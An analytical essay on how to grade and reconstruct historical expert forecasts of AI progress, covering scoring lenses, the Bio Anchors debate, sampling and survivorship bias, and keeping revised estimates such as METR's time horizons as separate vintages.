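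Many experts have given far more interviews about AI in recent years than they had by 2020. An expert with one recorded answer fits every scenario that agrees with it, while one with clear answers on all five conditions fits at most one scenario. If each answer had an even chance of fitting a given scenario, an expert with one answer would fit it half the time, and one with five answers about 3 percent of the time. The number of experts who match no scenario, whom deslop.media shows separately, could therefore grow from one snapshot to the next even if nobody changed their mind.

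A fair comparison uses the same people and the same conditions at both dates, which can leave very few people. On the AI Speedometer, a comparison that required all five conditions would cover a couple of experts at most, because so few have said anything that counts as an answer about government. Dropping the government condition would keep more experts but change what the scenarios mean.

### What a single lens hides

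A single lens avoids much of this trouble. Scoring 80 experts on one question requires 80 dated answers, while filling the whole AI Speedometer would require 4,640. The results are also easier to compare over time. Kokotajlo's history of AGI medians is easy to follow because it reduces each statement to one date, even if some of the conversions are doubtful.

The drawback is that one number per person, or one per panel, hides disagreement. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the paper on the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, experts' uncertainty about their own answers and their disagreement with each other each account for roughly half of the total variation in their forecasts. A simple case shows what that means. For a panel whose members count equally,

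Total variance = average of the experts' own variances + variance of their central estimates

Suppose one expert's forecast for AGI centers on 2035 and another's on 2055, each with a standard deviation of 10 years. The average variance within each forecast is 100, and the variance between their central dates is also 100. The total variance is 200, so the combined standard deviation is about 14 years. A chart that shows only the panel's average, 2045, leaves out both the uncertainty within each forecast and the disagreement between the experts, and neither expert gave 2045 as a central date.

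Combining many lenses into one figure can hide as much as using a single lens. deslop.media orders its seven scenarios from slowest to fastest and uses their weighted average position to set a needle for the pace of AI, which currently points to "steady." If the scenarios are numbered 1 to 7, a panel with all its weight on scenario 4 would get a 4, and so would a panel split evenly between scenarios 1 and 7. Readers can't tell from the needle which kind of panel produced it. deslop.media also shows the scenarios separately, and it declines to name a winner because the leading ones are within each other's margin of error.

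### The freedom to pick a flattering lens

Scoring through several lenses gives a more complete picture, but it also gives a grader more results to choose from. The State of AI Report's *Predictions* grades the annual AI review's own forecasts from its 2018 to 2024 editions. Of 69 predictions, it counts 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. The success rate is 48 percent if partly right predictions get no credit, 57 percent if they get half credit and 67 percent if they get full credit.

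The score also varies by topic, from 75 percent for predictions about industry to 38 percent for geopolitics and for investment. The team publishes all of these scores, but a less candid forecaster could advertise only the 75 percent. Some topics also have few predictions. The safety score of 67 percent comes from two hits and one miss, so a different verdict on one prediction would change it by 33 points.

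Luck makes selective reporting worse. Suppose a forecaster with no skill has a 20 percent chance of looking good through any one lens. With five independent lenses, the chance of looking good through at least one is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 percent. Real lenses usually overlap, so the figure would be lower, but someone who tries enough of them will probably look good through at least one.

A grader can also get the desired answer by choosing the weights. Suppose one forecaster gets 90 points for dates and 30 for explaining what would drive progress, and a second gets 50 and 60. With equal weights, the first forecaster wins by 60 to 55. If dates count for 30 percent and explanations for 70, the second wins by 57 to 48. Both sets of weights are easy to defend, especially for a grader who has already seen the scores.

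The remedy is to fix the lenses and weights before grading and then publish every result. If graders already know the outcomes, a good substitute is to use the divisions the forecaster made at the time. For example, a grader in 2026 can use the components listed in a 2020 forecast. Graders may still add a lens afterward, since events sometimes show that everyone overlooked something important, but they should label it as a later addition.

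### The biological anchors report

Ajeya Cotra's forecast of transformative AI, meaning AI with effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, is a good test because people disagree sharply about how to grade it. Cotra, who was working at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, shared *Draft report on AI timelines* on September 18, 2020. It became known as the biological anchors report, or Bio Anchors.

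Her method compares the computation needed to train transformative AI with the computation developers could use, both measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. She estimated the first amount by taking a weighted average of estimates based on several biological comparisons, or anchors, such as the computing capacity of the human brain. The second amount grows as developers spend more, hardware gets cheaper and better algorithms get more out of each operation. Her forecast is the date when the second amount reaches the first. Training GPT-3, the most advanced system at the time, had taken about 10²³ FLOP.

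In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander judges the forecast both through a single lens and through several. Going by its headline, an arrival date centered on the 2050s, he thinks it was about twenty years too late. He puts the current range of opinion between the late 2020s and the 2040s, and says Cotra's model gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as the current median. If transformative AI arrives by that median date, even a 10 percent forecast would have a Brier score of 0.81, close to the worst possible.

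That verdict is provisional because Alexander, by his own account, wrote before AGI had arrived. He was comparing an old forecast with newer ones, not with an outcome. He also treats AGI and transformative AI as the same milestone. A strict grader would leave the headline date ungraded for now and record only that most later forecasts, including Cotra's own, are earlier. By 2022 she had moved her date to 2040.

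Judged by its inputs, the forecast looks mixed. Alexander compares it, together with a 2023 successor model by Tom Davidson, with later estimates from Epoch AI. He finds both forecasts close on how fast spending would grow and how fast the price of computation would fall. Both left out the growing length of training runs. Their largest error was in algorithmic progress:

| Growth per year | Assumed | Later estimate |
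|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3× | 3.0× |
| Physical computation | About 2.8× (implied) | 3.6× |
| Effective computation (the two multiplied) | 3.6× | 10.7× |

The 2.8 comes from dividing 3.6 by 1.3. On these figures, algorithmic progress accounts for about three-quarters of the shortfall, measured in logarithms because the factors multiply.

The effect on the date can be large. If computation must grow by D orders of magnitude (powers of ten) and grows by a factor of g every year, the wait is

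Years = D / log₁₀ g

Growth of 3.6 times a year would close a gap of 12 orders of magnitude, roughly the scale Alexander mentions, in about 22 years, while growth of 10.7 times a year would take about 12. Cotra's model is more complicated, but the calculation shows how an error in one growth rate can move the date by a decade.

Cotra had warned readers that, of the model's four main components, she had spent the least time on algorithmic progress. Her main source was a study of image-recognition models, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 system had halved about every 16 months, an improvement of about 1.7 times a year. She lowered that figure because researchers can improve a narrow benchmark more easily than a transformative system. Even the unadjusted figure was far below 3.0. Alexander attributes the gap to researchers having already found most of the easy improvements on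 the image task, while frontier AI still had plenty of room to improve.

The later estimate, a threefold yearly gain reported in Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, includes improvements in data as well as new training techniques, so it covers more than algorithms. Algorithmic progress is also much harder to measure than physical computation. It is reasonable to say that Cotra's figure was too low, but the size of the error is less certain than the table makes it look.

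### Would the right inputs have given the right date?

Alexander argues that Davidson's model gives AGI in 2030 with Epoch AI's numbers, and that correcting the estimate of algorithmic progress alone would have brought Cotra's forecast very close to current ones. He relies on John Crox's *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* (2025), which supports his argument less than he suggests.

Crox started from a version of Davidson's model that predicted full automation of the economy around 2040. He raised the model's growth in effective computation from about 2.5 times a year to about 12, based on Epoch AI's data, but this moved the date only to late 2034. (Alexander's figures for the same comparison are 3.6 and 10.7.) To get to about 2030, Crox also assumed that the AI systems of 2024 could already automate about 2.5 percent of AI research and development tasks. This lowered the computation needed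 for full automation from 10³⁶ FLOP to 2 × 10³², a factor of 5,000.

*Takeoff speeds update crunch time* calls the change in growth rates uncontroversial and the change in the requirement more debatable. Changing the requirement alone moves the date from 2040 to 2032, a larger shift than the change in growth rates produces. Both changes together give late 2028. Crox's figure of about 2030 is a mean across his scenarios, which put full automation in 2026 (aggressive), 2027–28 (central) and 2035 (conservative).

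This matters for the input lens because the requirement is also one of Cotra's four components. Alexander thinks her anchors held up well, since the extreme ones roughly cancel out and leave the most plausible one near the average. But if Davidson's model needed a 5,000-fold cut in its requirement to match current forecasts, correct growth rates may not have been enough to fix Cotra's model either. Crox's result weakens the claim that one bad input explains the whole error, though it doesn't prove that Cotra's requirement was too high, because the two models are different.

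A simple count of correct inputs would also be misleading, because the components multiply and one bad growth rate can spoil the result even when the other three components are right. A fairer grade would weight each input by how much it moves the forecast date. Cotra gave readers tools for changing the inputs, which could have supplied these weights in advance. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, complained that the model was overconfident because it treated hardware prices and algorithmic efficiency as fixed values rather than ranges. Cotra described her doubts about algorithmic progress in the text, but they did little to widen the forecast.

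### Which lens is fair?

*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, rejects the emphasis on inputs and holds that the proof of a forecast is "in whether it was correct." It judges Cotra's forecast bad and that of her critic Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, much better. Yudkowsky had argued that Cotra's method couldn't work because estimates of something nobody understands have no connection to reality, and averaging several of them doesn't help. A commenter adds that anyone who rewards forecasters for something other than final accuracy will get that other thing instead.

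The strongest argument for this view is that readers used the date. Someone who planned for the 2050s gains nothing from learning that the spending estimate was good. Grading by inputs also misses whatever the forecaster left out. According to the reply, much of the recent speedup came from test-time compute, the extra computation a model uses while answering, which Cotra's model didn't include. Alexander considers this omission too small to matter over a dozen orders of magnitude.

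Scoring only final accuracy gives a lucky guess the same credit as a sound argument, and it doesn't show the next forecaster which part of the model to repair. Both lenses, final accuracy and the reasoning behind it, should also apply to Yudkowsky. He expected an earlier date than Cotra, which currently looks right, but he also expected a shift to some new paradigm, and Alexander thinks no such shift has occurred. Yudkowsky could reply that he had allowed for either route to short timelines, quick success with deep learning or the discovery of something better. Even so, "earlier than the 2050s" is much easier to get right than a probability for every year.

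Another objection, raised by a reader in the comments on Astral Codex Ten, is that social pressure might have settled Cotra's date in advance. If she had used a higher figure for algorithmic progress, the reader suggested, she might have unconsciously adjusted something else to keep the date respectable. Alexander replied that she had little room to do so, because only one usable study of algorithmic progress existed. The reader answered that her 2022 update had shortened her timelines through about five changes, none of which simply raised algorithmic progress, so she had other ways to reach an earlier date. The reader's suspicion would look much stronger if earlier drafts showed that the inputs had changed several times while the date stayed the same.

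When Cotra released the draft, she said she had focused mostly on the structure of the framework and that the particular estimates were "very much in flux." She drew this distinction before anyone knew how either would hold up, so it supports grading the structure as well as the date, but not replacing one grade with the other. A track record should give the headline forecast first, with its date and probabilities as published, because it is the claim about the future that readers can compare with rival forecasts. The grades for spending, hardware prices, algorithmic progress and the computation requirement should appear beside it to show where the error came from.

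## What can a history not show when it rests on the evidence collected so far?

A backcaster can date every statement correctly, exclude everything from after the cutoff and still produce a misleading history. A backcast of 2020 can include only the people and statements that someone has collected by now, and these may be a poor sample of what people thought at the time. Coverage is the share of combinations of person, question and date in a backcast for which someone has collected dated evidence. A backcast of 50 people on ten questions at four dates has 2,000 combinations, so if the backcaster has evidence for 300 of them, coverage is 15 percent.

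Low coverage can give a misleading picture of what people predicted, as forecasts from before 1980 show. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a collection of public predictions of human-level AI, has six from that period, and all six put it less than 30 years away. But *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reprints a 1972 poll in which the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists in or near the field how long it would take for computers to show adult human intelligence. One chose 10 years, 17 chose 20, 19 chose 50 and 25 chose more than 50. (The paper labels these figures as percentages, but they add up to 62, so they are probably numbers of people.) About 70 percent of the answers were 50 years or more.

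A history based on the six public predictions would suggest that experts expected human-level AI within a generation, but most of the people Michie asked did not expect it that soon. Timing may explain some of the difference. Müller and Bostrom call 1972 and 1973 turning years for AI, so any predictions from the 1960s may have come from a more hopeful period.

### Who and what is missing

Many people never put their views on record. Without Michie's poll, most of his respondents would probably have left no record of what they expected. People who volunteer predictions may also differ from those who don't. In *Publication biases toward shorter predictions*, AI Impacts argues that people are more likely to state a belief if they think others don't share it, and that those who expect AI soon have more reason to write about it. AI Impacts knew of no strong reason for the opposite bias, but researchers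 who expect AI very soon might keep quiet to avoid looking foolish.

Other people are missing because they aren't famous today. Suppose that 10 of 100 researchers in 2015 expected rapid progress. Later events made them look right, so by 2026 half of them are prominent, compared with one in ten of the other 90. A backcaster who starts from a 2026 list of prominent researchers will find five who expected rapid progress and nine who didn't, and will conclude that 36 percent expected it, when the true figure was 10 percent. Every quote may be genuine and correctly dated, but the backcaster has still used later information to choose whom to quote.

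A history can't include statements that exist but that nobody has found yet. At a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, 123 participants voted on the earliest that machines could simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Fifty chose "more than 50 years" and another 50 chose "never". The organizers didn't publish the results, and Müller and Bostrom had to get them directly years later. Until then, a backcaster studying that decade might have relied on a 2009 survey of 21 people at an AGI conference, who gave even odds of a machine passing the Turing test by 2040.

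Finally, nobody may have asked the question at the time. A reader in 2026 might want to know how many experts in 2012 thought that larger neural networks, trained on more data, would be enough for human-level AI. Müller and Bostrom's survey, from 2012 and 2013, comes close. About 40 percent of respondents named neural networks among the approaches that might contribute most, 37 percent named faster hardware and 36 percent large datasets. But nobody asked them whether those three things together would be enough, so a better search can't establish how many of them thought so.

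The choice of question can also determine whose views a collector finds. AI Impacts imagines ten authors who write books about the year 2050, each expecting AI in a different decade of this century. Only those who expect it before 2050 have a reason to mention it. A collector would find five predictions centered on the 2020s, although the median date expected by all ten authors is 2050.

### A median that moves when nobody changes their mind

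Suppose a collection has three forecasters' AGI medians from 2020, which are 2040, 2045 and 2060, so the group median is 2045. By 2026 the collection also includes four more people, with medians of 2030, 2031, 2032 and 2033, while the first three haven't changed their forecasts. The median of all seven is 2033, which is 12 years earlier. If the four newcomers already held the same views in 2020, nobody changed their mind, but readers who see the shift on a chart will probably attribute it to ChatGPT.

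Thin records cause a similar illusion under joint scoring, even when forecasters' answers are on file. In February 2008, the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia reported that its survey of 50 professional forecasters put growth for that quarter at 0.7 percent, down from 2.2 percent in the previous survey. Engelberg, Manski and Williams (2009) point out in *Assessing the Temporal Variation of Macroeconomic Forecasts* that only 42 of the 50 had answered the previous survey. The other eight had joined and six earlier respondents had dropped out, so the change in who answered could explain some of the fall.

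Turnover matters more when forecasters differ in lasting ways. Engelberg and colleagues found that forecasters who were unusually uncertain about inflation in one survey tended to be so four years later (a correlation of 0.55). They then compared the year-to-year change in the whole panel's median with the change among people who had answered both times. The two changes were almost identical for expected inflation but sometimes went in opposite directions for uncertainty about inflation. In 1998–1999 and 2001–2002, the whole panel seemed to become less certain, while the people who had answered both times became more certain. A change in membership may therefore leave a trend almost unchanged or reverse it, and which has happened is not clear from the full panel's median alone.

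### How much could the missing people change?

Suppose a backcast concerns 50 people, 10 of whom have a dated view on some question. Six of the ten agree with a statement, so the share among documented people is 60 percent. If none of the other 40 agreed, the share of all 50 would be 6/50, or 12 percent. If all 40 agreed, it would be 46/50, or 92 percent. In general, with coverage c and a share s among the documented people,

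Lowest possible share = c × s

Highest possible share = c × s + (1 − c)

The gap between these bounds is always 1 − c, whatever the documented people thought. With 20 percent coverage, the gap is 80 percentage points, and narrowing it to 20 points would require dated views from 40 of the 50 people. A standard 95 percent confidence interval for six out of ten is narrower, roughly 31 to 83 percent, but it assumes that the ten are a random sample, and people whose old remarks are easy to find rarely form one.

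The same calculation applies to surveys with low response rates. Müller and Bostrom sent their questionnaire to about 549 people and got 170 replies. The median respondent gave even odds of human-level AI by 2040. If everyone invited had replied, the share giving 2040 or earlier could therefore have been anywhere from about 15 to 85 percent.

The mix of respondents also affected the result. 65 percent of the people who had attended conferences on AGI replied, compared with 10 percent of the members of a Greek AI association. The AGI group made up a fifth of those invited but 42 percent of the replies. Its median was 2040, while the medians of the other three groups were between 2048 and 2050. The combined median was also 2040, a decade earlier than the median of the most-cited AI authors.

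Medians are harder to bound than shares. If more than half of the people are missing, as in the 2020 example, where only three of seven have a 2020 date, the group median could be almost any year. Engelberg and colleagues narrow the range by assuming that no missing person's forecast changed by more than the largest change among people who answered both surveys. In the example, the three people with both dates didn't change their forecasts, so this rule would put the 2020 median of all seven at 2033.

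Three people are a weak basis for that assumption, especially as Lifland's median once moved 12 years in 18 months. If the four newcomers' medians could have moved by up to ten years in either direction, the 2020 median for all seven people was between 2023 and 2042. The group's median could therefore have moved earlier, moved later or stayed the same by 2026.

### Armstrong and Sotala's dataset

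An influential collection of AI predictions had several of these problems. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) used a database of 257 predictions that two researchers had gathered for the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Ninety-five of these were about when human-level AI would arrive. Armstrong reduced each to a single date, for example by taking the midpoint of a range. He and Sotala reported that this date was 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made for 21 of 62 expert predictions and 13 of 33 non-expert predictions. They concluded that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from non-experts'.

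That conclusion rested on a misread spreadsheet. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the column apparently used to identify experts recorded how each prediction had been made, and one of its categories was "expert authority." Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was an error. Kurzweil, Brooks and at least three others appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups, so the analysis partly compared people with themselves. Grace could find the mistake because Armstrong and Sotala had published their data.

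AI Impacts also cleaned up the collection. It removed survey summaries, duplicates, repeated predictions by the same person within ten years, and entries that weren't about general AI, and it added some missing predictions. These changes reduced the collection from 95 entries to 65. When dates were assigned by Armstrong and Sotala's method, the average prediction moved from 2040 to 2046, but the median stayed at 2030.

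The original collection was also biased toward people who said yes. Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor had bet on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The collection included Kurzweil's yes as a prediction but left out Kapor's no. It also contained several predictions of "70 years" from a group whose members had apparently chosen among three answers: within 70 years, much later, or never. Only the first answer counted as a prediction, so the date in the collection came largely from the wording of the question.

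Armstrong later regrouped the cleaned data by profession. Predictions 10 to 25 years ahead made up 54 percent of the total for AGI researchers, 27 percent for other AI researchers and 47 percent for futurists. A collection with more AGI researchers would therefore make AI seem always about 20 years away. The groups are also small. AI Impacts counted 13 AGI researchers, so 54 percent is seven people. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, still reports the pattern of predictions 15 to 25 years ahead but warns that the dataset is limited.

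### Public statements and surveys give different dates

AI Impacts compared seven surveys with public statements by similar people. Three surveys gave medians later than the statements, by 7, 11 and 23 years. One gave a median two years earlier, and three fell within the range of the statements. AI Impacts describes the typical difference as around a decade on one page and less than a decade on another. The comparison is rough, and one set of interviews counts as both a survey and a source of statements. It is still better than Armstrong and Sotala's comparison, which AI Impacts notes used statements mostly from recent decades and survey data entirely from 1973.

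If different types of source predict dates that differ by even a few years, a change in the type of source over time can create a false trend. The wiki page *Timeline of AI timelines* lists only individual predictions up to 2001, but mostly surveys from 2011 to 2017. If surveys tend to give later dates, experts will seem to have become more cautious between those periods even if their views stayed the same.

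The wiki also has no entries for 1966–1987, 2002–2010 or 2018–2020, and none after November 2023. A 1975 snapshot based on it would include Alan Turing, Herbert Simon and I. J. Good, but not Michie's 67 computer scientists. It gives the combined median of 2040 from Müller and Bostrom's survey but omits the later medians of three of the four groups. The editors list what they still need to add, including early optimism at the 1956 Dartmouth conference and changes in Metaculus forecasts. They also suggest including "some famous people's views," which would fill gaps but could worsen the bias toward prominent people.

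### What investment funds show about the size of the bias

Nobody seems to have measured how much selecting for present prominence distorts a history of AI opinion. The closest well-measured parallel is in databases of hedge funds, private investment funds that choose whether to report their returns.

Survivorship bias arises when a database drops funds that have closed, since many closed because they did badly. Liang (2000), in *Hedge Funds*, compared two large databases and found that this bias exceeded 2 percentage points of annual return. Most databases have kept the records of closed funds since 1994. Backfill bias has been harder to remove. It arises when a fund joins a database after a run of good results and the database adds its earlier returns. Jorion and Schwarz (2017), in *The Fix is In*, found that the average annual return in one major database was 10.16 percent with these earlier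 returns and 5.66 percent without them.

The bias grows as new funds add their past returns to a database. In the data that Jorion and Schwarz used, which ran to early 2016, backfilled returns made up about 5 percent of the returns for 2015, 41 percent for 2005 and 93 percent for 1995. In the 2006 version of one database, they made up only 6 percent of the returns for 2005.

Collections of opinions about AI can grow in the same way. Suppose a forecaster becomes well known in 2024 because one of her predictions came true, and a collector then adds everything she has said since 2016. Her old quotes are as genuine as the funds' old returns, but the collector probably wouldn't have looked for them if she had been wrong. A collector can also introduce survivorship bias by dropping people who have left the field or stopped giving interviews.

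Backfill can also create false patterns. In Jorion and Schwarz's data, small funds seemed to outperform large ones by about 3 percentage points a year, but this advantage largely disappeared without the backfilled returns. Little-known AI forecasters could likewise seem to outperform famous ones, because collectors have little reason to search for an obscure person's failed predictions.

The size of the bias in fund data can't be used to correct AI forecasts, and even its direction may not carry over. *The hedge fund industry is bigger and has performed better* (2020), a paper from the US Office of Financial Research, argues that hedge funds did better than people thought when they had to rely mainly on commercial databases. Funds can be missing from a database without having failed, and the AI researchers missing from the record weren't all skeptics either.

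### What a backcaster can do

The cheapest remedy is to print the number of documented people at each date. It doesn't correct the median, but it warns readers when the group has changed. A fixed panel, made up of people with evidence at both dates, can then appear beside the full one. For the seven invented forecasters, the result would look like this:

| | 2020 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People with a dated forecast | 3 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
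| Median of everyone documented | 2045 | 2033 |
| Median of the three documented at both dates | 2045 | 2045 |
| Possible median of all seven, if no newcomer moved more than ten years | 2023–2042 | 2033 |

Fixed panels shrink quickly if every member must have left evidence at every date. Staff at the Philadelphia Fed once considered a panel of forecasters who had answered every survey from early 1999 to mid-2004, but Engelberg and colleagues report that no forecaster had done so. Comparing two dates at a time keeps more people. Even then, a fixed panel includes only people who speak about AI repeatedly, so it shows whether they changed their minds but may not represent anyone else.

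A stronger remedy is to choose people from sources of the period, such as conference programs, author lists or the signatories of an open letter. For a snapshot of 2013, a backcaster could use Müller and Bostrom's list of the 100 most-cited living AI authors, compiled in May of that year, and search for statements by each one. The list favors older researchers because it counts citations from all years. But it can't favor people who became famous after 2013, and its fixed size lets the backcaster calculate the share of people whose statements were found. To keep this advantage, the backcaster has to record the searches that find nothing.

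Jorion and Schwarz recommend using only the returns reported after a fund joined the database, and accept losing some valid data. Deleting each fund's first 12 or 24 months, the usual shortcut, reduced the percentage of backfilled returns by only 18 or 28 percent. For AI forecasts, their rule would eliminate most of the early record, since collectors found much of it years later. But a backcaster can still log when and why each person entered the collection, then check whether the result changes after excluding people who entered because of a successful prediction.

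Some years have too little evidence for any group estimate. AllianceBernstein's *Rooting out biases in hedge fund data* (2012) starts its performance history in 1996 because the database had too few funds in earlier years. A backcaster could likewise require at least ten people and 50 percent coverage before reporting a median. These thresholds are arbitrary, so the backcaster should choose them before seeing which years they remove. The chart should show a gap for those years, with no line drawn across it.

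### Is a sparse history better than none?

Readers will still have some idea of what experts thought in the years a history leaves blank, but they may get it from memory and hindsight. A median based on three people can therefore seem better than no data.

Evidence from three people is enough to answer some questions. For example, Simon wrote in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a man could do within 20 years, which disproves the claim that nobody expected human-level AI by 1985. In the example of 50 people, six dated statements show that at least 12 percent agreed, even though the views of 40 of the others are unknown. If more old statements of agreement turn up, the backcaster can raise that minimum in a revised version.

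Claims about what most experts thought, or how their median changed, need much better coverage. A few predictions can mislead more than having no data, which would at least force someone to admit that they didn't know. Someone with only the six early predictions might confidently say that computer scientists in 1972 expected "less than 30 years," and Michie's poll suggests they would be wrong. For years with so little data, a backcaster can publish the individual statements with their dates and leave out the group median.

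## Why should a revised backcast be kept as a separate series?

A backcast of January 2022 can change in 2026 if the backcaster finds an old interview, adopts a different rule for turning words into dates, or changes the panel (the list of forecasters the backcast covers). If the new figures replace the old ones, readers can't tell which of these changes caused the difference. Anyone who quoted the old figure will also seem to have got it wrong.

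Overwriting also lets backcasters who know the outcome make past forecasts look more accurate, even if they make only valid corrections. Suppose a group median needs ten corrections, of which five would each move it a year earlier and five would each move it a year later. A backcaster who knows that progress was fast, and looks only for mistakes that made the group seem slow, will move the median five years earlier, although all ten corrections together would leave it unchanged. Readers who have the old series and a list of the changes can at least notice that all the corrections went the same way.

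### How much of a revision comes from evidence and how much from method?

Suppose a backcast covers seven forecasters, and its first version has dated evidence for five of them. Forecaster B never stated a median. At the start of January 2022 he gave a 40 percent chance of AGI by the start of 2036, which the backcaster converted to a median of 2041 by assuming the same chance of arrival every year. The backcaster then finds old interviews with F and G. Later she adopts a new conversion rule, in which the yearly chance starts at zero and rises steadily. If a forecaster gives probability p to arrival within t years, the new rule is

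Median wait = t × √(ln 2 / −ln(1 − p))

For B, with t = 14 and p = 0.4, the wait is 16.3 years, so his median becomes 2038.

| Forecaster | First version | After finding two interviews | After changing the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2032 | 2032 | 2032 |
| B (converted) | 2041 | 2041 | 2038 |
| C | 2045 | 2045 | 2045 |
| D | 2055 | 2055 | 2055 |
| E | 2060 | 2060 | 2060 |
| F | – | 2033 | 2033 |
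| G | – | 2036 | 2036 |
| **Group median** | **2045** | **2041** | **2038** |

The group median moved seven years, four because of new evidence and three because of the new method, but that split depends on the order of the steps. If the backcaster had changed the rule first, B would have moved to 2038 and the group median would have stayed at C's 2045, because the rule affects the median only after the interviews have made B the middle forecaster. The interviews would then have accounted for all seven years.

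Neither split is more correct. The backcaster can publish all four results: 2045 with neither change, 2041 with only the interviews, 2045 with only the new rule, and 2038 with both. If readers want a single split, she can average the two orders, which attributes 5.5 years of the shift to evidence and 1.5 to method. (Game theorists call this average the Shapley value.) Three changes would produce eight combinations and six orders, so publishing a version after each change and stating the order is usually easier.

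The same thing happens with real data. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, publishes a "time horizon" for each model. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model should complete half the time. In January 2026 METR changed both its tasks and the software that runs the tests. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives all four combinations for OpenAI's o3:

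| | Old software | New software |
|---|---|---|
| Old tasks | 94 minutes | 78 minutes |
| New tasks | 116 minutes | 119 minutes |

The two changes together added 25 minutes. If the software changes first, it subtracts 16 minutes and the new tasks add 41. If the tasks change first, they add 22 minutes and the software adds 3. Some of this is random variation between test runs, and METR concludes from a wider comparison that the software had a relatively small effect.

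METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) contains another example, which random variation between runs can't explain because the paper reanalyzes one set of results. METR adjusted the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 for errors in the estimated human times. The adjustment lowered the horizon by 36 percent with the standard curve, but by only 6 percent with a curve that has the same slope for every model.

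### Vintages in economics

Governments often revise economic statistics, so economists keep vintages, which are copies of a series as it stood on publication and are not changed by later revisions. Croushore and Stark (2000), in *A real-time data set for macroeconomists*, describe a collection of quarterly vintages of the major economic series and give an example in which revisions affect forecasts. The Philadelphia Fed publishes the collection as its *Real-Time Data Set for Macroeconomists*. The St. Louis Fed runs a similar archive, ALFRED, where users choose a past date and get the figures as they stood then. *A Real-Time Data Set for Macroeconomists* (1999) uses different vintages to examine whether the findings of key papers hold up.

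Vintages are particularly important for judging decisions. Orphanides (2001), in *Monetary Policy Rules Based on Real-Time Data*, took a well-known formula for setting interest rates and applied it both to the data that officials had at the time and to the revised data. The recommendations differed considerably. The formula, known as the Taylor rule, is

Interest rate = 2 + inflation + 0.5 × (inflation − 2) + 0.5 × output gap

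The output gap is the percentage by which the economy's output exceeds the level it can sustain. Suppose officials measured inflation at 3 percent and the output gap at −3 percent, so the rule gave a rate of 4 percent. If later revisions put the gap at zero, the rule gives 5.5 percent. Officials who set the rate at 4 percent followed the rule exactly, but a historian with only the revised data would conclude that they had set it 1.5 percentage points too low.

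The data set *The Federal Reserve's output gap* shows how to lay out such an archive. It has a row for each date and a column for each vintage, with the vintage's date in the column name, such as "960516" for May 16, 1996. That column shows what the Federal Reserve's staff believed in May 1996, and each row shows how their view of a single quarter changed. A backcaster can copy this layout, with snapshot dates as rows and versions of the backcast as columns.

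The 1996 column records what officials believed in 1996, and no later column can replace it. But the first version of a backcast of 2022 records only what a backcaster thought in 2026, so it is no closer to the forecasters' real views than later versions based on more evidence. It is still worth keeping because it records what the backcaster told readers.

When statistical agencies change a classification, they also rebuild old series to match, and they call this backcasting too. European agencies, for example, adopted a new list of industries, NACE Rev. 2, from 2008. An agency that still has records of individual firms can assign each firm to a new category. Otherwise it classifies firms under both systems for an overlap period and uses the resulting shares to convert older totals. If a fifth of an old industry's sales belong to a new category in the overlap period, the agency can assign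 a fifth of that industry's earlier sales to the same category, though this share is less likely to be accurate for years further back.

A backcaster who adopts a new definition of AGI should likewise reclassify each quote. Shifting the whole series by two years because the new definition made a two-year difference in 2026 would be much less reliable.

### METR's time horizons

METR's January revision substantially changed its time-horizon estimates for past models. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered 53 of those it kept, so the suite grew from 170 tasks to 228. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, while GPT-5's rose from 138 to 214 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5's from 289 to 320. Lower estimates for older models and higher ones for newer models made the trend steeper, and the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

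METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so the revision also slightly changed what METR was measuring. METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models in the old version, partly because some were no longer publicly available. If it had deleted the old estimates for the unavailable models, it couldn't have reproduced them. Backcasters who use a language model to interpret old interviews have the same problem, because the company that runs the model may withdraw it.

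Readers can easily mistake a revision for news about the world. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a LessWrong post, says the most relevant news in the update is that METR's estimates of AI progress "have gotten a lot faster," and contrasts them with METR's old doubling time of seven months. But the seven-month figure covers the whole period since 2019. For the period since 2024, the old version already gave a doubling time of 109 days, or about tenfold growth a year, and the revision shortened it to 89 days. So most of the fall from seven months to 89 days comes from using a more recent period. Readers can work this out because METR published both versions.

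Graders also need the old version to judge people who used it. Suppose that in late December 2025 a forecaster started from Opus 4.5's 289 minutes and extended the trend since 2024 by one year. She would have predicted a horizon of about 49 hours. The same calculation with the revised figures gives about 93 hours. A grader with only the new series might call her too cautious, even though she had used the data available to her.

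METR has preserved most of what such a grader needs. Its regularly updated page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, offers Time Horizon 1.0 and Time Horizon 1.1 as separate series. The January announcement lists the old and new values side by side, and METR has released the data for both.

METR's correction on March 3, 2026 is harder to trace. For each model, METR fits a curve to the test results:

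Chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a task takes a human, h is the model's time horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR had mistakenly included a penalty for large values of β, which made all the curves slightly too shallow. Correcting this lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent and had less effect on earlier ones. The corrected horizon for Opus 4.6 was 11 hours 59 minutes. If its horizon fell by the full 20 percent, the February figure was about 15 hours.

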